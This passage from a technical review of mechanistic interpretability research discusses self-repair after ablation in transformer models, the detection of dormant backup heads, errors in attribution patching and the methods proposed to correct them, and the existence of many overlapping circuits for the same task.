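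### Layer normalisation enlarges what is left

Even a head in the last layer, with no attention or MLP computation after it, can show self-repair. The only step left that could respond is layer normalisation, whose divisor, S, grows with the size of the residual stream. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The new divisor, S′, is then smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more:

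Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

In one head that Rushing and Nanda chose because it shows the effect well, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation and on all tokens with zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. This estimate is rough because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

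Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference, because it multiplies the difference and not the full logit. A 2% increase adds only 0.05 to a difference of 2.57. Results from Gong and colleagues fit this. When they held the divisors at their original values throughout GPT-2 small, the IOI backups kept about 81% of the importance they gain when the name movers are missing, so rescaling is not the main reason for the backups' response.

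### Neurons stop opposing the head

MLP neurons can compensate in the same way as the negative name movers. Suppose a head directly adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and 70% of the head's direct effect appears to have been repaired. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's normal subtraction erasure and its loss after ablation anti-erasure.

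In several models, many neurons in the last MLP block compensate when an attention head is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most on a given token made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the block has 11,008 neurons. The neurons that compensate differ from text to text. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

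Rushing and Nanda suspect that, alongside a few top neurons, about 40% of the neurons in the last block make small changes that largely cancel. The changes in the top few can therefore add up to the whole block's compensation even when thousands of others have responded, so this match doesn't show that a few neurons do all the repair on each token.

### Softmax moves the attention elsewhere

Self-repair can also happen inside a single head. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) point out in *GIM* that when one token's score falls, softmax may shift the attention to another token that carries the same information, so the head's output barely changes.

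Suppose an attention head has three tokens to attend to. The first two each have a score of 2.2 and a value of 1, and the third has a score of 0 and a value of 0. Since e^2.2 is about 9, softmax gives them weights of about 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. Ablating a token here means setting its score to 0.

| Ablated scores | Weights | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.95 |
| First | 0.09, 0.82, 0.09 | 0.91 |
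| Second | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each single ablation lowers the output by about 0.04, but ablating both lowers it by 0.28, so the interaction is about +0.20. In Edin and colleagues' illustration, the first two tokens share all the attention and act as an exact OR gate, so the output changes only when both are removed. Any earlier component that helped set one of the two attention scores will also look unimportant.

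Edin and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by ablating the two highest scores, first separately and then together, in attention patterns where several tokens contributed substantially. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and they report that the pattern is common across models. They estimated the effect on the output from gradients instead of running the rest of the model, so that later components could not also compensate. The experiment therefore isolates the softmax mechanism, but it doesn't measure how much of a model's overall self-repair comes from it. They mainly wanted to correct gradient-based estimates of importance, which the same redistribution can push close to zero.

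### How can one find a dormant backup?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups because they already knew which heads to remove. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set of components, here the three name movers, and the method looks for others that become important once that set is gone:

1. Ablate one candidate head in the intact model and record how all the output logits change.
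2. Ablate the primary set and use the resulting logits as a new starting point.
3. Ablate the candidate on top of the primary set and record how the logits change from that new starting point.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second. The result is the candidate's score.

To get the size of a change v, they weight each token by its probability p in the intact model:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

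Here v̄ is the weighted average change, so raising all logits equally counts as no change. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so the method works even when that answer is unknown. Scoring all 141 candidates takes 283 ablated runs per prompt.

Removing the primary set is necessary in the worst case, as Gong and colleagues prove with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and the output is

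y = q + (1 − q) × b

In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b, and neither ablating b nor changing it slightly has any effect. The same is true of n, which isn't in the formula. Any score based on a component's own activation, gradient and single ablation in the intact model must therefore be the same for b and n. When q is 0, the output equals b, so ablating b lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

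On the IOI circuit, the measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard importance scores for the intact model and 0.603 for single ablation. The result also depended on which heads were removed, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average of only 0.40.

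Despite its high ranking score, the method placed only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads and six among its top twenty.

The proof is also limited to scores computed for each component in isolation. Gong and colleagues also measured how strongly each head's output in the intact model varies with the outputs of the name movers. This measure scored 0.93, nearly as high as their own method. Relationships between heads in the intact model are thus good clues to which heads are backups, but showing what those heads do after a failure still requires an intervention. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the known backups at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

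The method also gives some evidence about the order of the interactions. The change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set. With three name movers, there are three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Gong and colleagues repeated the search using only the pairs and still scored 0.927, so pair interactions contain most of the information needed to rank the backups in this circuit. This is encouraging for the low-order claim, but the ranking could be good even if the higher-order terms were large.

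Results outside this circuit are less striking. In eight other models, the researchers looked for heads that could stand in for missing induction heads. The heads they selected did better than randomly chosen ones in all eight, but did better than the simpler choice of the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

Whether a circuit should include backup components depends on what it is meant to explain. Edin and colleagues argue that a component that contributes only after an ablation should get no credit for the original output. They note that even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, nobody would say that cancer helped kill him in 1914. That is right if one wants to know what produced a particular answer. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model needs to know which components would take over, so a circuit without the backups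 is incomplete.

### Was the compensation there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components always respond to the signal from an earlier one, in fixed proportion. Ablating the earlier component changes that signal, which reveals the response. In their account, nothing needs to switch on after the ablation, although the word "backup" suggests a component that waits until something breaks.

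They tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each prompt had a partner with the opposite answer and almost the same wording. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and the researchers called these the core. They then varied the core's signal along a scale they call the dose, λ:

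- λ = +1 leaves the core at its normal value.
- λ = 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, which removes the true-or-false signal.
- λ = −1 gives it the value it has on the partner prompt.

At each dose they measured the contribution of later directions, meaning single neurons or other fixed directions in which a component writes. A positive contribution supports the right verdict. They found that it follows, approximately, a straight line:

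E(λ) = own + gain × λ

The "own" term is what the direction contributes independently of the core. A direction with a negative gain is a counterweight because it opposes the core's signal. One neuron in Gemma-2 9B has an own term of −0.33 on true statements and a gain of −0.73. It contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06 in the intact model and −0.33 when the core's signal is removed. An ablation study would count this 0.73 increase as self-repair, although the neuron's own term and gain have not changed.

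Of 81 later directions, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which reinforce the core. The high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

Ordinary ablations can change a component's signal by quite different amounts. If a core neuron has an activation of 3 on the prompt and 1 on its partner, the midpoint is 2, and setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2. This pushes the signal well past the opposite answer instead of removing it. Resample ablation changes the signal by a different amount with each replacement. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this variation accounts for much of the apparent noise in self-repair, which is plausible but would need testing on the heads and texts that Rushing and Nanda used.

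The straight line is only an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at three doses and then checked two more, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses better. Because the new doses lay between the fitted ones, the results are better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is straight. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off.

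They also tested the account on IOI by gradually swapping the name signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of ten later heads, seven responded linearly, all opposing the change. The strongest was negative name mover 10.7, with a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Four of the seven were known backups, with gains between −0.02 and −0.13. Two other backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response. With a different reference run, all ten heads had reliable gains, so the exact count deserves little weight. The evidence is strongest for 10.7, which researchers already knew opposed the name movers, and considerably weaker for the backups.

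### Two accounts that overlap

Conditional co-ablation and the dose account partly describe different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A backup is dormant if it contributes nothing in the intact model. Its coupling is its gain, or how fast its contribution changes when the earlier signal changes. A dormant backup can still have a coupling. In the formula from the proof, y = q + (1 − q) × b, the backup's contribution is 1 − q. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, this contribution rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, with an own term of 1 and a gain of −1. The perfectly dormant backup is therefore also a perfect counterweight, whose two terms cancel in the intact model, where q = 1.

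Gong and colleagues' own data fit this account. When they scaled down the name movers' output in four equal steps, the average damage from also ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. But this is an average over eight heads, so it could look smooth even if individual heads switched on at different points.

Those eight heads don't all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most similar to name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Head 10.6 is harder to explain with the dose account. Gong and colleagues use it as their main example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are ablated. Yet the head barely responded when Ahmad and colleagues swapped the name signal.

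The results may differ because the experiments remove different things. Swapping the signal changes which name the name movers promote, but it preserves anything they write regardless of the name. That could include a marker that some name has already been copied, as the iterative inference hypothesis would predict. Setting the heads to zero removes this marker too, so a backup that activates only when the marker is absent would respond to zero ablation but not to the swap.

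An experiment could separate these possibilities by testing each backup on its own. The researcher would start from the intact model and weaken the name movers in small steps of perhaps 5%, keeping the layer normalisation divisors fixed. One series would change only which name the heads promote, and another would shrink their whole output. At each step, the researcher would ablate the backup and record the damage.

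If the dose account is right, the damage should change from the first step, and a line fitted to the first few steps should roughly predict the result of removing the name movers completely. If a backup switches on instead, its effect should stay flat until the name movers are weak enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a component would refute their account wherever it occurred, and that they haven't ruled it out. The difference matters for circuit discovery because researchers could detect a standing coupling by making small changes to an almost intact model, but would miss a backup with a threshold until they happened to remove enough of the right components.

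## When do gradient estimates of importance go wrong?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component, which quickly takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion places to patch in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, treating each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate place. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects using attribution patching, a method Neel Nanda proposed.

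The estimate uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. Let δ be the change in a component's activation from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, and let g be the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation in the clean run. The estimated effect of noising the component is:

estimate = g · δ

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the slope at the clean activation to extrapolate linearly to the corrupted one. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g for every component. Scoring the whole model therefore takes only that pass and two ordinary runs to record the activations.

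Even rough estimates can be useful. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied attribution patching to edges and built circuits from the edges with the largest scores. This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), recovered hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But on a task about Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by exact patching, and they tended to be about twice as large as those effects.

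### A tiny gradient and a large effect

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and s is the first token's score minus the second's. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.500, a drop of 0.498. But the curve's slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015, or 3% of the true effect. Starting from the corrupted prompt overestimates the effect instead. The slope at s = 0 is 0.25, so the predicted rise is 1.5, three times the true one. That would put the weight at 2, but it can't exceed 1.

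The softmax redistribution that Edin and colleagues describe can also push gradients close to zero. With some output measures, the gradient is exactly zero for every component. One example is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from its original ones. It is zero in the clean run and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

Kramár and colleagues also found errors from cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and indirectly, through later layers that counteract the direct effect. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is +0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total about zero.

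Underestimates like these are more harmful than overestimates. Researchers can recheck the highest-scoring components with exact patching and remove those with inflated scores, but this check misses important components whose scores are close to zero.

### Three repairs

Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP\*, that treats the two problems separately. When it patches a query or key, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what comes afterwards. In the example above, it would get the change in attention weight right, but its estimate of the final effect still assumes that the rest of the model responds almost linearly. To break up cancellations, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. This helps only if blocking one layer at a time separates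 the opposing effects.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) instead averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The method is called EAP-IG, after an older technique, integrated gradients. In the softmax example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives a drop of 0.498, which is correct to three digits. The original EAP-IG takes the slope at one end of each step, which would give 0.35. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints, which are more accurate and require no extra computation.

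EAP-IG has a different drawback. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts, so all components change together, and a component's score can differ from the effect of noising it alone. Suppose two components combine like an AND, y = a × b, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising either one alone lowers y by 1. Along the blended path, the slope with respect to a is b, which averages ½, so each component scores ½. The scores add up to the correct joint effect of 1, but neither matches the effect of noising one component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that EAP-IG mixes interactions between components into their individual scores.

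In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG's scores for single edges were not consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's. But it ranked the few most important edges better, which seems to have been enough for its circuits to match or exceed the faithfulness of EAP's.

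*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient that leaves out some nonlinear responses. For example, it holds the layer normalisation divisor constant, and it treats the activation function GELU(x) = x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1, as x times a fixed number.

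At x = −0.75, the gradient of GELU is almost zero, while Φ(x) is 0.23. If patching raises x to 2, the output rises by 2.12. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.002, and RelP predicts 0.62. RelP is closer, but its estimate is still far too low because it holds Φ(x) fixed, when Φ(x) actually increases with x.

The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with those from exact patching on 100 IOI prompts. Each cell lists the result for attribution patching first, then RelP.

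| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models are large, but the results for Qwen2 7B show that the rules don't suit every model equally well. The choice of rules also determines which components the method can find. One available rule holds attention weights constant, so it would assign no importance to a component that works only by changing where later heads attend, as the S-inhibition heads do in the IOI circuit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use that rule in these experiments.

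### Measuring the error with curvature

Zhang and Wang offer a more general account. They write the error of attribution patching as:

exact effect − g · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to the component's activation, so the first term measures how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes between the original and patched activations. Halving the patch therefore cuts the first term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth.

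From this they derive a reliability score:

|δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

The score is near 0 when curvature hardly affects the estimate and near 1 when the curvature term is about as large as the estimate. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate corrects most of the error, provided the remainder is small. Computing this term doesn't require the whole matrix H. One backward pass gives g, and a second differentiates g · δ to give the Hessian-vector product Hδ.

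In the softmax example, the curvature term at s = 6 is −0.044 and the estimate is −0.015, so the reliability score is about 3, which clearly warns that the estimate is unreliable. Adding the curvature term gives a drop of 0.059, still far from the actual drop of 0.498, because the curvature at s = 6 is a poor guide to the steep part of the curve. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one gives a drop of 0.488. In general, the limit on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

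The score is sensitive to large errors but not very precise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

### Does the error come from the component or from the rest of the network?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from a nonlinear function at the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the curvature of the activation function f at the neuron's input z with the curvature of the model's final output with respect to z. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large in three model families, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates made them worse, with the error exceeding 750%.

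This comparison is not quite like for like. If a = f(z) is the neuron's output and M is the output measure, the chain rule gives:

M″(z) = M′(a) × f″(z) + M″(a) × f′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how strongly the model's output depends on the neuron. The second comes from the rest of the network. f″(z) alone omits the scaling, so it could predict the error badly even if the rest of the network were linear.

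Other results in the same paper suggest that the curvature of a neuron's activation function causes much of the error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches to neurons' inputs but only 4.3% for patches to their outputs. Everything after the activation function is the same in both cases, so the function itself probably accounts for most of the difference. For attention heads, by contrast, all of the error must come from later parts of the network, because Zhang and Wang patched the heads' outputs, which pass through no further nonlinear function within the head.

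### How much does the correction help?

Across all attention heads, the one-step correction reduced the median error by 72% in Pythia-410M, 75% in GPT-2 small, and 90% in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. The median errors were already low before the correction, at 4% to 7%. The next table covers only the five most important heads on each task, where errors matter most, and gives their average error as a share of the range of exact effects.

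| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

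The correction works well for IOI in most models, but in Pythia-410M a single step more than doubles the error because the patches are too large for the curvature at the starting point to predict their effects well. On factual completion, most of the error remains even after five steps.

That last result is puzzling because, for a smooth function, adding steps should bring the estimate ever closer to the exact effect. The same is true of integrated gradients applied to one head at a time. Yet on factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, both methods level off at an error of about 41%. On IOI in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from a mismatch between what the estimates and the reference patching measure, rather than from curvature.

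Better estimates can change which heads are included in a circuit. In the IOI task, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect under exact patching, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 26 heads would have left it out. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Before the correction, the top 20 heads included 19 of the exact top 20, and afterward they included all 20. Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, although the original IOI study classed it as a previous-token head.

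On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the five-step correction raised the overlap with the exact top five from 70% to 83%. The ranking of all heads hardly changed in either task, so the correction mainly helps with heads near the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. Zhang and Wang also tested whole circuits on six combinations of model and task. The five-step correction beat EAP and EAP-IG on both measures of faithfulness in all but one, IOI in Gemma-2-2B.

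### Checking a few components exactly

A follow-up paper casts doubt on whether the correction is worth the computing time. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches in Qwen3-8B, partly because they ran the patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. Still, if each head needs its own product, patching the head exactly is likely to be faster and leaves no error.

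Their alternative relies on many estimates for the same prompt being wrong in the same direction. In each MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B that they tested, they measured 256 of the 14,336 neurons exactly. They used 64 of these, chosen to be representative, to find the median error, and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by that amount. The other 192 were the neurons with the largest estimates. This lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. Plain attribution patching was already off by less than 2% of the total effect, so there was little error to remove.

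Errors also recur across prompts. On factual completion in two Qwen models, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in estimates of heads' average effects by 75% to 79%. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same approach raised the error by 52%, probably because the heads were measured mainly on prompts where their estimated effects were unusually large.

### What a perfect score for each part leaves out

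All these repairs aim at the effect of patching one component. When two components change together, the second-order approximation of their joint effect is:

g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + ½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

Attribution patching gives the first two terms, and Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next two. The last term, the cross term, approximates the interaction between the two components. It uses the curvature at the clean run, whereas the exact formula for INT uses an average. In the product y = a × b, attribution patching gets both single effects of −1 exactly right, but they sum to −2, so the cross term of +1 is needed to get the joint effect of −1.

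A model with n components has n(n − 1)/2 cross terms, or 523,776 for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring them takes on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. That seems too pessimistic. One product gives a component's cross terms with all the others, so n products should be enough. But those products would describe only the curvature at the clean run, and patching every pair exactly does take a number of runs that grows with n².

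A tempting shortcut is to compute one product for all heads at once, which is how Zhang and Wang describe scaling their correction to larger models. But head i's share of that product is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other heads j

so it includes the head's cross terms with every other head. Like EAP-IG, this mixes interactions into what should be a score for one component.

A head's cross terms can be large compared with its own curvature term. On IOI prompts in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues took the square root of the sum of each head's squared cross terms and divided it by the head's own curvature term. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. Some of this growth occurs because more heads mean more cross terms. If all the cross terms were the same size, a ratio of 77.2 would make each about 2.3 times as large as the head's own term. The ratio doesn't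 show how many cross terms are large, or how they compare with the heads' first-order effects.

Cross terms matter when a researcher uses a ranking to choose a set, because the ranking can lead to a worse circuit even if every score in it is exact. Suppose a circuit may keep only two of four heads. Ablating A or B alone lowers the output by 0.1, and ablating C or D alone lowers it by 0.3, so a researcher following the ranking would keep C and D. But if A and B back each other up, removing both might lower the output by 1.0, while removing A and C would lower it by only 0.4 if those two don't interact.

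Hanna and colleagues found that more accurate scores don't always produce better circuits. On IOI, circuits built from exact patching scores reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those built from EAP and EAP-IG scores with the same output measure levelled off at about 0.6. But on a task where the model names an object's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a more faithful circuit than exact scores. One possible reason is that EAP-IG computes its gradients while the other components are partly corrupted, which is closer to the conditions of a faithfulness test. Hanna and colleagues also caution that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

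Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so it can detect when an edge becomes important after its backup is removed. However, it can't recover edges that EAP discarded, which may include the edges of dormant backups.

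## Does each task have one small circuit?

A small subgraph that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the mechanism the model uses, though researchers often infer that it is. Other subgraphs may reproduce the behaviour equally well, as in the earlier five-step example, which has 32 equally small circuits. The model may also solve different examples in different ways, in which case a circuit based on all of them combines several mechanisms.

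### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested the inference on networks so small that they could try every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They then ran every subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

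Each of these circuits also allowed many interpretations. The researchers listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit. Across all the circuits, that makes more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also produced more than one explanation. The researchers wrote down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates, then searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect only if replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

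The test accepts any subnetwork that works, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only in redundant parts. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced this number. Language models learn many tasks, which might leave them with fewer possible explanations than these toy networks, but their larger size should have the opposite effect.

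Stricter tests can narrow down which circuits explain a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which either of two pathways, A or B, is enough to produce the output. Three circuits reproduce the behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves A and B tied. But if researchers also replace the value of one pathway at a time with its value on another input, only the circuit with both pathways predicts every result. If researchers haven't run such interventions, the paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit.

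### Pushing repeated searches apart

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so nobody can try every subgraph. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead ran repeated searches and penalised each new one for reusing edges that earlier searches had chosen. They started from an existing method called DiscoGP, which gives every edge an adjustable score and turns the score into a decision to keep or delete the edge. The search adjusts these scores, but not the model's weights, to minimise

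L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λₒ L_overlap

The λ values set how much each term counts:

- Fidelity is low when the kept edges alone give the right answers.
- Sparsity grows with the number of edges kept.
- Completeness is low when the rest of the model fails without the circuit.
- Overlap is the new term. It equals (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges that earlier searches chose. Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, l_e is an edge's score, and σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

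A new search therefore reuses an old edge only if the edge helps enough to outweigh the penalty for reusing it. Deleted edges carry zeros instead of average or corrupted activations, so they can't pass on leftover information. Chen and colleagues call a subgraph that works under this condition a sheaf, but it is a circuit in the sense used so far.

Two circuits for IOI, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in at least one of them. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46.

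The table shows that the penalty accounts for much of this separation. The last column gives the overlap between two circuits found by ordinary searches that started from different random values. BLiMP is a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
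| Grammar (BLiMP) | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% |
| Choosing "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

Chen and colleagues ran twenty penalised searches on IOI. The circuits had 929 edges on average, but only 11 edges were in all twenty. The pattern was the same in Pythia-160M, where 39 of the 11,470 edges used at least once were in every circuit, although these circuits were right only about 80% of the time.

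Other discovery methods also gave varying circuits. ACDC processes the heads of a layer in an arbitrary order, and changing that order produced IOI circuits that averaged 353 edges and had 174 in common. Replacing only the names in the prompts changed the circuits that EAP found.

Results from Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, show that the overlap between circuits also depends on the success criterion. When circuits had to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. When they only had to choose the right name, the figure was 6.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the broader criterion keeps edges that have little to do with the task. But it is also a stricter test of whether a circuit does what the model does, so some of the variety probably arises because the narrower criterion is too weak.

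### A shared core of three edges

Circuits with low overall overlap can still share a small core that they all depend on. The 11 edges common to all twenty IOI circuits reach more than 90% accuracy by themselves. Most of the other edges in each circuit may therefore contribute little, and the low overlap may largely reflect differences among them.

The circuits also differ more in their edges than in their components. A and B share 64% of their components but, by the same measure, only 4.1% of their edges. However, each circuit has few edges but uses roughly 70% of the model's components, and two random sets of that size would already overlap by about 54%.

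Chen and colleagues searched the 11-edge core for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a path of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover. It lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model, yet it can nearly solve the task alone. The deleted edges suggest an explanation. The head's query and key inputs are zero, so it must attend equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

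If this is right, the three edges solve IOI by counting names, which is not what the head does in the intact model. A good test would be a prompt that mentions both names twice. Counting would give a tie, so if the intact model still clearly favoured the correct name, it would have to be using something other than counts.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The interaction between two edges is therefore about +68 percentage points, and removing edges one at a time misses nearly all of it. This result is hard to explain if the three edges form a single path, because removing any one would break it. The result needs replication before anyone draws strong conclusions.

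The case that the core as a whole is dispensable is also weak. Removing the three edges from the IOI circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that could not use these edges never exceeded 80% accuracy. Searches succeeded without them only when Chen and colleagues separated the prompts by name order, which makes the task easier. If the second of the two names is the repeated one in every prompt, as in the example with Mary and John, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can be right every time without detecting which name is repeated.

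### Why many subsets can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues propose a general explanation, the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. It holds that a task has many faithful circuits with little overlap, because the number of possible circuits is so large that many of them must give nearly the same output. Their proof has four steps:

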